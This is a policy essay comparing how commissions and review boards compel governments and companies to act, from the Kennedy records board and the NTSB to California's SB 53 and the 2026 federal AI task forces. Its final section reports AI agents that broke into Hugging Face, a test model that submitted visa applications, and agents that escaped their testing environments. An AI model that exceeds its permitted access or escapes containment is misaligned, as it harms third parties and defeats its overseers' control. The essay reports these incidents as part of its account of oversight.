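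The board's members and staff held high-level security clearances and could search agencies' files themselves, so they did not depend entirely on knowing which documents to request. Each agency also had to describe its searches in a statement signed under penalty of perjury. The board considers the records it found outside the files agencies had identified to be among the most important in the collection.

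By the time it closed in September 1998, the Assassination Records Review Board had voted on more than 27,000 records. Agencies had agreed to release at least 33,000 more without a vote. Officials had learned how the members tended to decide and began applying the board's guidelines without being asked. The board's power to order releases therefore seems to have worked mostly by leading agencies to release records voluntarily. This evidence comes from the board itself, but anyone can check it against the collection of more than four million pages, which is open to the public.

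The board's main difficulty was time. The first President Bush signed the act in October 1992 but left the appointments to Clinton, and the members took office only in April 1994. Congress twice extended the board's life. Agencies had processed many records before the board issued any guidelines, and had to redo much of that work.

The board's votes also left some passages secret. The act required full release by October 2017 unless the president certified that release would cause identifiable harm grave enough to outweigh the public interest. President Trump postponed many releases when the deadline arrived, and President Biden postponed some again. Kennedys and King (2025), a website that campaigns for disclosure, objects that presidents postponed records in bulk. In January 2025 Trump ordered the remaining records released, and that March the Archives published more than 63,000 pages in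 one day, as Stengle (2025) reported.

While the board existed, an agency had to defend each deletion before five people who had read the document. By 2017 it had to convince only the president, and no independent body argued for disclosure. The board had anticipated part of this problem in its report, which lists the law's application after the board closed among the act's major shortcomings and recommends giving the National Archives the authority and money to continue the work. The public's ability to enforce the board's decisions is still in dispute. Kennedys and King (2026) argues that each decision was a final legal order, and that researchers cannot ask a court to enforce orders they have not been allowed to see.

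### A duty to answer

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. It is a permanent agency, but like a commission it can only advise. When it sends a recommendation to the transport secretary, the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* gives the secretary 90 days to reply in writing. The secretary must say whether the department will adopt the recommendation fully, partly or not at all, and must include a timetable for any promised action and detailed reasons for any refusal.

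The National Transportation Safety Board publishes its recommendations and the Department of Transportation's replies. On airline safety, the secretary of transportation must also report to Congress every year on recommendations the department has refused or not finished carrying out, and explain any missed deadlines. These rules don't require the department to agree with a recommendation, and the section of law that contains them sets no penalty for a late or weak reply.

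The board keeps each recommendation open until it is satisfied with the response or gives up. In 2025 it closed 67 as acceptable and nine as unacceptable, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*. The resulting 88% success rate for recommendations closed that year overstates recipients' compliance, because a recommendation can stay open for years while they delay. The figures also include companies and state agencies, which the duty to respond does not cover.

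*Up in the Air*, by Featherston, Sterman and colleagues, examined 1,396 recommendations that the NTSB had made since 2000 to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the transport secretary's department. Nearly a quarter had either ended in action the board found unacceptable or been replaced by a new recommendation after a later crash. Another 187 were still open, and the board was dissatisfied with the FAA's response to about a third of those. The FAA had therefore carried out at most a little over 60% of the recommendations to the board's satisfaction.

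That is only slightly above the 56% Tama found for the main proposals of crisis commissions, but the NTSB's test is much stricter, because it covers every recommendation and requires the recipient to have done what was needed. The comparison is still rough, because aviation recommendations are often technical and narrow, outsiders can see whether an aircraft has the right equipment, and the same investigators repeat their requests for decades.

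An agency can have good reasons to refuse a recommendation. A former FAA administrator told Featherston and colleagues that his agency had to weigh the costs and benefits of a new rule, while the NTSB could recommend whatever it liked. But delays can also be deadly. In 2016, after a crash in Akron, Ohio, the NTSB asked the FAA to require flight data recorders on all charter and other on-demand flights. It has repeated the request five times, after accidents that killed at least 19 people.

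Even a very public disaster doesn't guarantee a full response. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025) says that the transport secretary acted immediately on the urgent recommendations the board issued that March. The board's final report, in January 2026, made 50 recommendations. Six months later the NTSB complained that the country was no closer to fixing many of the safety gaps. By then the Senate and the House had passed different bills and had not reconciled them, according to Aerocorner's *NTSB Presses Congress to Enact All 50 DCA Collision Safety Fixes*. The secretary's duty to respond did not settle that disagreement, and it did not apply to the army.

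Congress has imposed a similar duty for a temporary commission in a more secretive field. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had already disbanded when section 247 of the 2022 NDAA became law in December 2021. The section, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247*, required the defence secretary to report every year for two years on each of the commission's recommendations to his department. He had to give a plan, a timeline and the resources required for each one he intended to follow, and justify any finding that one was inadvisable or unfeasible. He also had to brief the defence committees every year on progress and spending.

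This section was more demanding than the transport rule about money, but weaker in other ways. The reports went to congressional committees, and the section did not require anyone to publish them. It covered only one department and expired after two years, when much of the implementation would barely have begun. The secretary could also answer that his department was already doing what the commission asked. He had to explain why he thought so, but in a secret field this was the answer outsiders were least able to check, and the commissioners were no longer in office to dispute it.

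### A binding board that nobody joined

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created the Independent Payment Advisory Board to control spending on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, and gave it powers beyond advising. Hahn and Davis (2013) explain in *The Independent Payment Advisory Board* that Congress was responding partly to the rising cost per patient.

Each year Medicare's chief actuary would compare expected growth in spending per patient with a target set by law. If growth exceeded the target, the board would have to propose enough savings to close the gap. The health secretary would then carry out the proposal unless Congress overrode it under a special fast procedure. If the board failed to produce an adequate proposal, the secretary would have to write one. The act barred the board from rationing care, raising premiums or cutting benefits, so most of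 the savings would have come from payments to insurers, drug companies, doctors and, later, hospitals.

The Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB) was to have 15 full-time members, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. KFF's *FAQs* (2017) records that it still had none more than seven years after it was created. Spending growth had stayed low enough that the actuary never triggered the procedure. In November 2017 the House voted 307 to 111 to abolish the board (Porter 2018), and in February 2018 Congress repealed it as part of a budget act. AJMC's *Goodbye, IPAB* (2018) describes almost universal opposition to the board from medical groups.

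The empty seats alone would not have disabled the procedure, because the secretary had to step in even if the board had no members. This avoids the problem that stopped the privacy board whenever it lacked a quorum. But it also meant that one of the president's officials could end up with the power Congress had meant for 15 independent experts, which gave critics another reason to object.

Default adoption was therefore never tested here, and the case shows only that Congress would not keep it. Unlike a base-closure round, the procedure had no end date, so doctors and insurers faced the prospect of cuts every year and had a strong reason to keep lobbying for repeal. Nobody had an equally strong interest in defending it, because spending growth was low and the procedure was never used.

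### What the Constitution allows

The Constitution restricts who can appoint members of a panel whose decisions are binding. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled that people who exercise significant authority under federal law must be officers of the United States. The president must appoint such officers with the Senate's consent, although Congress can let the president alone, a court or a department head appoint lesser ones. Leaders of Congress cannot appoint either kind.

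Congressional leaders chose nine of the ten members of the 9/11 Commission, so Congress could not have made that commission's decisions binding. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission had an additional obstacle because four of its members were serving legislators, whom the Constitution bars from holding another federal office. They helped get the commission's proposals into law, but they could not have served on a panel with binding powers.

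The Justice Department raised concerns about appointments while Congress considered the bill on the Kennedy records. Under the final act, the president nominated the board's members, the Senate confirmed them, and the president could remove them only for specific causes. That protection would be doubtful after the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision on the Federal Trade Commission, because ordering the CIA to publish documents looks like an exercise of executive power.

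Congress also has to tell a panel what standard to apply. It cannot delegate its power to make laws, but it can let others fill in the details if the statute contains what the Supreme Court calls an "intelligible principle". Judges have applied this test leniently. The Supreme Court has not struck down a federal statute for delegating too much to the government since 1935, and in 2025 it upheld a telephone subsidy scheme by six votes to three. The criteria for closing bases are far more precise than many that courts have upheld.

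Delegating power to private parties is legally riskier than delegating it to a government body, because in 1936 the Supreme Court refused to let coal producers set binding terms for their competitors. Congress can reserve seats for an industry on an advisory commission, but a law that let companies write binding rules for one another would be vulnerable to legal challenge.

The main limit on default adoption comes from *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha, a student from Kenya, had overstayed his visa, and the immigration service decided to let him remain. The law allowed either house of Congress to cancel such a decision, and in 1975 the House did so. The Supreme Court ruled that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure in both houses and presenting it to the president.

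Congress therefore cannot keep a simple veto over a panel. To reject a list of bases, it had to pass a joint resolution, which the president, who had already accepted the list, could veto. Congress would then have needed two-thirds of both houses to override him, so 146 representatives or 34 senators could have saved the list if every member voted.

Default adoption also can't rewrite existing statutes. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the president cancel individual spending items after signing a bill, because repealing part of a statute requires another statute. Congress can give officials a power and let a panel decide when they must use it, as it did with military base closures. But a commission that wants a new criminal offence or a warrant requirement still needs Congress to vote for it.

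### Whether binding panels bypass elected officials

The main objection to these panels is that they are undemocratic. Grealy (2017), in *Examining Bipartisan Legislation to Improve the Medicare Program*, testified for an alliance of health companies that the payment board did not respect the right of elected legislators to set Medicare policy. The alliance's members had money at stake, but the argument doesn't depend on that. If the board's 15 appointees reduce a patient's access to a doctor by setting payments too low, the patient cannot vote them out.

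Defenders are partly right to reply that legislators decide in advance what the panel may do and can still stop it. Congress authorised only a fixed number of base-closure rounds at a time and could specify the criteria. From 1991, the Senate also approved the commissioners. The list needed the president's approval, and voters could punish both him and the legislators who had started the process.

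Congress's power to block a commission's recommendations is more limited than it sounds because overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds majority. Under the act that created the payment board, Congress could replace a proposal with equivalent savings by ordinary legislation, although the Senate needed three-fifths of its members to consider anything weaker. Eli's Hospice Insider's *Legislation* quotes Representative Jason Lewis's complaint that blocking the board would take a two-thirds majority. The act did not require one, but a president who supported the board could have made it necessary in practice by vetoing the replacement.

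Setting the terms in advance is therefore the more important safeguard, but it protects legislators only against problems they foresee. Congress never set a spending limit or a savings target for base closures. It learned how much that mattered in 2005, when it could stop the round only by rejecting every item on the list. The payment board's terms were tighter, but a single Congress had set them for all later ones. A time limit would have answered much of that objection by requiring later legislators to renew the arrangement.

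The objection is weakest where elected officials have a personal interest in the decision. British MPs used to vote on changes to the boundaries of their own constituencies. They postponed one review in 2013, and ministers never put the next one, completed in 2018, to a vote. A 2020 act removed Parliament's vote and required ministers to implement the independent boundary commissions' proposals. The new boundaries applied at the 2024 election. Parliament had written the formula for constituency size, so it mainly gave up the chance for MPs to protect their seats.

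The same reasoning would support a binding panel on how Congress oversees intelligence, where members refused to give up their committees' powers in 2004. Such a panel would work less well there because the Constitution lets each house set its own rules. Either house could agree to follow the panel and then reverse the result by simple majority.

For the Kennedy records, the president could overrule the board on any document but had to do so personally. This left the choice with an elected politician and made it harder for an agency to get its way unnoticed. Among these designs, it is probably the best answer to the democratic objection.

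### Closed lists and open-ended rules

Default adoption suited base closures because everyone knew what could be on the list. Closing a base required no new legal definitions, and the public could easily see whether it had closed. The procedure worked less well as the recommendations became more open-ended. In 2005 the Pentagon used it to reorganise the armed forces as well as to close surplus bases, and vaguer instructions left more room for expensive new buildings.

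Some reforms in secret fields can also be written as a fixed list. A panel could list surveillance programmes to end, offices to merge or old files to make public, and Congress could make the list take effect by default. Someone with access to classified information would still have to confirm that a programme had stopped. But a recommendation to "supervise surveillance effectively" cannot simply take effect on a given date, because someone has to write the rule, fund the supervisor and change the rule when the technology changes.

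For continuing regulation, the Kennedy records board is a better model. In 1994 its members could not have listed every decision they would make, but Congress gave them one question and one standard of proof, and their votes gradually built up what they called a "common law". A similar body could rule on requests for access to secret files or on whether a company may withhold a test result. It would need to be permanent, since the board's influence faded after it closed, and the president would need to keep the power to override its rulings for it to be constitutionally secure.

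Where a commission's proposals require new statutes, Congress can promise to vote on them by a certain date without amendments. This is constitutionally simple, because nothing becomes law until both houses pass it. But the promise doesn't help if the commission's members can't agree. In 2011 Congress offered such a vote to a joint deficit committee of six Democrats and six Republicans, which produced no plan.

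A duty to respond can apply to almost any subject and leaves decisions with the people who already make them, so it is the easiest of these rules to enact and the easiest for a government to satisfy without changing anything. The transport version is stronger than section 247 mainly because the replies are public and a permanent body judges them. In a secret field, the agency could publish which recommendations it had refused and send its classified reasons to an overseer with clearance. The overseer would need the right to inspect the agency's files, especially when the agency claimed it had already carried out a recommendation.

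## Commissions on AI that have already reported

The AI commission whose proposals the defence secretary had to answer under section 247 closed in October 2021. It was created by statute and had a staff and allies on the defence committees. Congress enacted many of its proposals, but none of them imposed safety duties on companies that develop AI. In June 2025 a small group of academics with no formal powers reported to the governor of California. Within four months the state enacted SB 53, which puts such duties on the largest developers.

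### A commission told to advance AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the defence act for fiscal 2019. According to the preface of the commission's *Final Report*, its task was to recommend ways to "advance the development of artificial intelligence" and related technologies for national security and defence. The statute also asked about ethics and the risks of military AI, but most of its questions concerned research, the workforce and competition with other countries. The commission had no subpoena power, but it had little need for it on those questions, since it could describe a shortage of programmers in the Pentagon, for example, without seeing a company's internal safety tests.

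*This Group Pushed More AI in US Security* (Simonite, Wired, 2021) reports that members of Congress nominated 12 of the 15 commissioners, the Pentagon two and the Commerce Department one. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. The other members included Andy Jassy, who later ran Amazon, Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google's cloud business. Their companies competed for Pentagon contracts, and Schmidt had invested in a defence contractor. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who had helped organise protests against its military work, called the commission "extraordinarily conflicted". Its executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, replied that most commissioners came from outside the technology industry.

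The commissioners decided early on to publish proposals every quarter, as they became confident in them, rather than save their advice for the final report. The commission's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) explains that they did this because Congress was about to settle the next year's defence bill and budget. They attached draft legislation, as the Solarium commission did that same month. Tama and Kirchhoff had suggested in their 2019 memo that the commission pace its work around two big moments, the interim and final recommendations. Publishing quarterly was less dramatic but gave the commission more chances to get a proposal into a bill.

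The commissioners approved the final report unanimously and submitted it on 1 March 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). It ran to 756 pages. In *Joint Written Testimony*, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) told two House subcommittees that they had also drafted bills and executive orders so that Congress and the president could move quickly. Jim Langevin, the Solarium commissioner, chaired one of the subcommittees.

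Bajraktari told Defense Daily that the commission would spend its remaining six months promoting its proposals, starting with the "low-hanging fruit". Four days after it closed, Schmidt announced a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, with Bajraktari as chief executive. The former 9/11 commissioners had kept lobbying in a similar way, but they had no billionaire founder like Schmidt and had to raise money from donors.

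### Nineteen recommendations and 190 laws

The commission's own count of its first success is fairly modest. It said the defence act for fiscal 2021 contained "over 19" of its recommendations, according to ExecutiveGov's *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October; Robert Work Quoted*. Simonite gives the number as 19.

*U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), in the AI newsletter The Batch, opens with a much larger figure, claiming that the commission's recommendations were "enshrined in over 190 laws in 2021", and credits Wired. The version of Simonite's article that circulated that November doesn't contain that number. Further down, the newsletter also gives the figure of 19, from the commission's former spokesperson, Tara Rigler.

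The larger figure can't be right, because Congress passed fewer than 100 public laws in 2021. Most likely somebody added a zero to "over 19" and mistook recommendations for laws, although nobody seems to have confirmed this. The 19 recommendations were provisions of a single act, which became law on 1 January 2021 when the Senate overrode President Trump's veto. Trump had objected to other parts of the bill, and the commission's proposals survived his veto because they were part of that bill.

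No complete count exists for later acts. NDIA (2021), the defence industry's trade association, lists other measures that included the commission's proposals, among them the Intelligence Authorization Act and the US Innovation and Competition Act. The Senate passed the latter bill in June 2021 but the House did not, although Congress used parts of it in the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022.

Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Secure Several AI Commission Recommendations In HASC's FY '22 NDAA* reports that the House committee's version of the fiscal 2022 defence act included nearly a dozen amendments based on the commission's advice. Langevin and the Republican Elise Stefanik sponsored them. According to Lamberth (2021), several of the commission's recommendations reached the final act. Congress therefore enacted more than 20 recommendations in the two defence acts, but a precise total would require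 matching hundreds of pages of proposals with the statutes.

The success rate is even harder to establish. The summary of the first quarterly paper lists 15 proposals on the workforce alone, and Defense Daily's *National Security Commission Approves Latest AI Recommendations* reports 35 more in a later batch that year. If 19 of these 50 had passed, the rate would be 38%. The true rate was lower, because the first paper also contained proposals on other subjects. But many of the 50 were addressed to government departments and didn't need a vote in Congress. The result is broadly in line with Tama's rates for agenda commissions, though he counted only the main recommendations.

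Some of the 19 also differed from what the commission first asked for. In March 2020 it wanted the head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon's office for spreading the use of AI, to report directly to the defence secretary. Congress had him report to the deputy secretary instead, which was still a promotion, but a strict researcher would record it as partial adoption. In 2022 the Pentagon merged the centre into a larger office for data and AI.

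### What kind of law passed

The table sorts the commission's main results by what they required and of whom.

| Kind of measure | Enacted | Not enacted, or only in part |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Subsidies for chip factories | $32 billion a year for civilian AI research |
| Organisation | New reporting line for the Joint AI Center; optional Pentagon steering committee; task force on shared computing for researchers | Technology council under the vice president; academy for digital officials |
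| Government use of AI | Training for personnel staff; assessment of recruits' computational thinking; more exchanges with industry | Much of the proposed independent oversight |
| Safety duties on developers | None | Hardly any proposed |

The commission had the least success with its largest funding request. It first asked Congress to double civilian spending on AI research to $2 billion, then called in its final report for further doubling each year until spending reached $32 billion in 2026. In *Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari*, Bajraktari was still asking senators for the $32 billion in 2023. In May 2024 the Senate AI Working Group, a bipartisan group that included the majority leader, urged colleagues to reach that level "as soon as possible", but this endorsement did not commit Congress to funding it.

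Congress authorised subsidies for chip factories in the fiscal 2021 defence act and provided about $52 billion for the industry in August 2022. The commission had argued for this, but so had chipmakers, the Pentagon and many legislators worried about China, and shortages during the pandemic strengthened their case. Implementation still lagged. In 2026 GAO recommended that the Commerce Department make plans and timelines for meeting the 2021 act's requirements on a national semiconductor centre, chip packaging and an industry advisory committee.

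Organisational changes cost less, but some were weak. The commission wanted a committee of senior defence and intelligence officials to push new technology through the bureaucracy, but the 2021 act allowed the defence secretary to establish one without requiring it. The commission also wanted a national computing resource for researchers who cannot afford what large companies use. In response, Congress created a temporary task force to plan the resource. The task force recommended much the same thing, and the National Science Foundation opened a pilot in January 2024, partly with computing that companies had donated.

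Rigler also credited the commission with a State Department cyberspace bureau that the department approved in January 2021. But the department had told Congress that it planned the bureau in June 2019, before the commission published anything. The Biden administration replaced that bureau with one that opened in 2022, which the Solarium project counts as one of its own successes.

The commission did propose restraints on the government's own use of AI. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021) sets out practices for national security agencies to adopt. In December 2022 Congress told the White House budget office to consider those practices when it wrote guidance for federal agencies. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, welcomed the commission's calls for risk assessments,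 an independent auditor and a larger role for the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, but complained that the report asked Congress for no substantive limits on how the government could use AI (*AI Commission Report Recommends Key Safeguards, But No Binding Limits*, 2021).

No proposals fall in the group of safety duties on developers. The commissioners' testimony summarises proposals on subjects from nuclear weapons policy to patents, and none would make a company test a model before release, report an accident or admit an inspector. The commission did call for controls on exporting chipmaking equipment, and in October 2022 the Commerce Department imposed sweeping controls on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those rules bind private firms, but they protect an American lead and do not require anyone to check whether a model is safe. Section 247 created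 duties only for the Pentagon, and AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, classes it as applying mainly to the government.

The fiscal 2021 defence act also required the government's standards institute to write a framework for managing AI risks, but companies can ignore it. The requirement came from a bill that the House science committee's leaders had introduced. *Generative Influence* (2026), a report by Public Citizen, a consumer group that favours regulation, says Congress had still not regulated AI "in any meaningful way" by early 2026.

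This is poor evidence that Congress rejects commissions' advice on regulating AI companies, because this commission gave almost none. Its mandate explains that at least as well as the fact that some of its members came from the industry. Congress had asked how to speed up AI development, at a time when the best models could barely write a coherent page.

### The lawsuit over its records

At first, the commission met in private and refused requests for its papers. EPIC sued in September 2019. The case depended on two open-government laws: the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request an agency's records, and the Federal Advisory Committee Act.

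In December 2019 Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that the Freedom of Information Act applied to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The government had argued that a body that only gives advice isn't an agency. McFadden relied on the commission's own statute, which called it an independent establishment of the government, and on the Act, which covers any "establishment in the executive branch". The government then argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee. McFadden rejected that argument in June 2020, so the commission had to open its meetings and publish its papers, as advisory committees must.

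The commission held its votes in public from then on, and anyone could watch the final one on YouTube. EPIC obtained many documents, including the commissioners' ethics forms with the details of their disclosures blacked out. It also obtained Tama and Kirchhoff's memo. The released version gives the adoption rates for past commissions but hides nearly all the advice on staffing, building coalitions and timing reports. It also shows that Kirchhoff was then working for Schmidt Futures, the chairman's philanthropic organisation.

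The final report had more on privacy and civil liberties than the first quarterly paper. Open meetings may have encouraged this, but so may the extra year of work. EPIC still found no binding limits in the report. The lawsuit let outsiders see more of how the commission reached its advice, but it could not change the question Congress had asked.

### California's veto and working group

California's legislature passed a much stricter measure, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year. The state's attorney general could have sued over harm or an imminent threat. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them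 in risky settings. *Adam Thierer Testimony* notes that many Democrats in Congress had written to Newsom to ask for the veto.

Newsom announced at the same time that he had asked three academics to help design better rules. They were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court who headed the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 that summer and had founded an AI company. A governor who vetoes a bill and appoints a panel can look like he is stalling, which is roughly what Kitts says presidents do.

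The group had no statutory basis and could not compel a company to hand over anything. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published on 17 June, relied on published research, simulations and the history of other industries. Twenty-four named experts, none listed as affiliated with an AI company, reviewed the draft, which came out in March. The report took no position on any bill and set out eight principles under the motto "trust but verify".

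The group's lack of access shaped its advice. It found "systemic opacity" in the industry, with little public information about where companies got their data, how they secured and tested their models, or what happened after release. The group had no subpoena power, which it might have used to try to uncover these facts. It advised the state to make companies disclose them routinely, which would also help whoever writes the next rules.

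### What SB 53 took from the report

Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

| The report's advice | In SB 53 | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Publish information about safety, security and testing | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it; all covered developers must publish a report with each new model | Training data; most effects after release |
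| Let independent experts verify companies' claims | Large developers must state how far outsiders took part in assessing risks | Compulsory audits; legal protection for outside testers |
| Set up a system for reporting harmful events | Report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Less serious harms; public access to the reports |
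| Protect whistleblowers | No retaliation against employees who work on severe risks; an anonymous channel at large developers | Contractors and employees in other jobs |
| Choose thresholds carefully and update them | Yearly official advice on changing the definitions | Any change without a new statute |

A separate California law already required some disclosure about training data, so that omission matters less than the others. The loss of independent audits is more serious. The July 2025 version of Wiener's bill would have required them for large developers from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the final vote. Without auditors, the state mostly has to trust companies' accounts of their own tests, so SB 53 falls short of the verification in the report's motto, "trust but verify".

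SB 53 is a binding reform because it includes a penalty, which has no counterpart in the eight principles. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. But that is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a negligible share for the largest companies.

SB 53 requires each developer to follow the framework it publishes, so how much the law binds a developer depends on what the developer writes. Each one decides which risks make a model too dangerous to release and which safeguards are enough. It can also rewrite the framework, if it publishes any material change with reasons within 30 days. The attorney general can therefore enforce little against a company that promises little, although customers and critics can read what it promised.

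The law also keeps some of the secrecy the working group had complained about. Developers can remove trade secrets from what they publish, as long as they describe the kind of material removed and justify the deletion. The state's public records law does not cover the incident reports, and the emergency office will publish only an anonymised summary each year, starting in January 2027.

### How much the report caused

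SB 53 became law 104 days after the working group's final report, compared with 148 days for the law that followed the 9/11 Commission's report. But the working group had an advantage, because a bill and a determined sponsor already existed. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. By the end of February, before the group had published its draft, the bill included whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. On 9 July, three weeks after the final report, he added requirements for published frameworks and incident reports, and said he was following the group's advice.

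Those additions weren't new either. SB 1047 had included safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protection a year earlier. Sixteen AI companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, so part of SB 53 turned that promise into a legal duty. Bommasani and colleagues noted that legislators in Illinois and New York were considering similar bills with outside audits. New York's legislature passed its bill on 12 June 2025, five days before the California report came out.

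The report's main effect was probably on Newsom. He had rejected Wiener's first bill and needed a reason to accept the second. The report let him sign a narrower law that followed the advice of experts he had chosen, and his office said that SB 53 built on its recommendations. This resembles Tama's account of how a respected panel makes an old proposal safer to support. It also helped that the person who appointed the panel was the one who had to sign the bill, as with President Bush and the Robb-Silberman commission.

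The report may also have influenced what kind of law passed. SB 1047 would have exposed developers to lawsuits over the harm their models might do. The report concentrated on disclosure, and so does SB 53. This focus made the bill easier for companies to accept, and Anthropic, one of the developers it covers, endorsed it in September 2025. But Wiener knew the governor's objections from the veto message and would have had to write a milder bill even without the report.

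Without the working group, California would probably still have passed some law on whistleblowers at AI companies. A law requiring published frameworks and incident reports seems less likely to have passed in 2025, though quite likely to have passed within a few years, given what New York was doing. The group sped up a reform that already had support, but its involvement may be why the reform lacks the stronger parts of SB 1047. We can't conclude from one case, with such a persistent sponsor and one party controlling the legislature, that an expert panel would do as well in Washington.

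### The first year, and attempts to override the law

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The first prominent accusation of a violation came in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and the Midas Project read the framework as requiring extra protection for such a model against harmful actions it might take on its own. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

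The dispute shows how much depends on the wording of a company's framework. A developer that finds its promise inconvenient can argue about what it meant and make the next version vaguer. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so the Midas Project could complain but not sue. No penalty appears to have become public by the autumn. Companies may have complied, or the attorney general may still have been investigating or lacked the facts to bring a case. Outsiders will have little evidence until the first annual summary of incidents.

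Republicans in Congress had tried to stop such laws before SB 53 existed. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a large tax bill. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of a House hearing that month, Representative Russ Fulcher warned of a "patchwork" of state laws, while Representative Yvette Clarke objected that the ban would take away existing consumer protections. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to one. If it had stayed in the bill, the attorney general could not have enforced SB 53.

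The industry kept pressing for a single federal policy. In October, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported on a new group, Build American AI, an offshoot of a political fund that planned to spend tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 elections. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told officials to look at withholding some broadband money from states whose laws they considered onerous. The order did not repeal SB 53, because a president needs a court to strike down a state law or Congress to override it.

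In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to do that for state laws that regulate how companies develop AI. *Explosive warning issued about who's really pulling Trump's strings* (2026), from the strongly partisan site AlterNet, quotes a legal researcher named Arnold, who thought "AI development" was the wrong category of laws to attack. It also quotes the Senate Republican leader, John Thune, who said many of his members worried about "trampling" states' rights. A bill would probably need 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans would have to win over Democrats and settle their own doubts. Congress had apparently not passed one by the autumn, when federal reviews of the AI companies were under way, and SB 53 remained in force.

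## What the frontier AI reviews of 2026 can compel

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. By December, two research organisations had examined the attack, a White House task force was preparing advice for the president on AI, and members of Congress were arguing over whether to set up their own review. The task force and the researchers depended on what AI companies chose to show them. The Federal Trade Commission could demand documents from these companies, but it is a permanent regulator with its own laws to enforce.

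### A task force with no statute behind it

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. "Super intelligence" is the term he has ordered federal agencies to use for artificial intelligence. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the force. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, noted that the force had no statutory authority or budget. Clayton's post as Director of National Intelligence gives him no authority over private companies.

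Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force formally adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. It then had 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to advise the president. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, which relied on press accounts of the charter, the advice should cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The advice goes to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

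The task force also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, who are to examine cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability". The White House said no new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting, according to Bloomberg, as cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

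Companies hold most of the facts, and their employees don't answer to Clayton, so the task force can't get files just by asking colleagues, as a task force of officials usually can. Its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification of incidents, and Michael is to build a system for reporting breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force cannot fine a company for reporting late or search its records, but the company would risk angering the president, which could be expensive if it wants government contracts.

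Ferguson has more leverage in his other job at the FTC, which can demand documents and ask a court to enforce the demand. He had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a research non-profit, over agents that escaped their testing environments. The investigation may uncover facts that the task force can't get. But the FTC enforces consumer protection and competition law, which has no rules on how to contain a model, and it isn't allowed to publish trade secrets it obtains.

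The Justice Department announced its own AI task force on 5 November. Prosecutors can compel evidence too, but only about suspected breaches of the law. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* says the group focuses on misuse of AI by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters, and will advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation".

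The Super Intelligence Force can probably meet in private under the Federal Advisory Committee Act's exemption for groups of federal officials. The reported charter lists two outsiders as participants, but their presence may not affect the exemption. In a 2005 case about Vice President Cheney's energy task force, a federal appeals court ruled that outsiders who take part without a vote don't count as members.

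Most of the science advisers come from outside government, and their council is an advisory committee under the act, so the president would have a year to respond to Congress on any public report they gave him. The only duty to respond therefore seems to apply to the report the task force commissioned, not to the task force's own advice. The act sets no penalty for a late or empty response.

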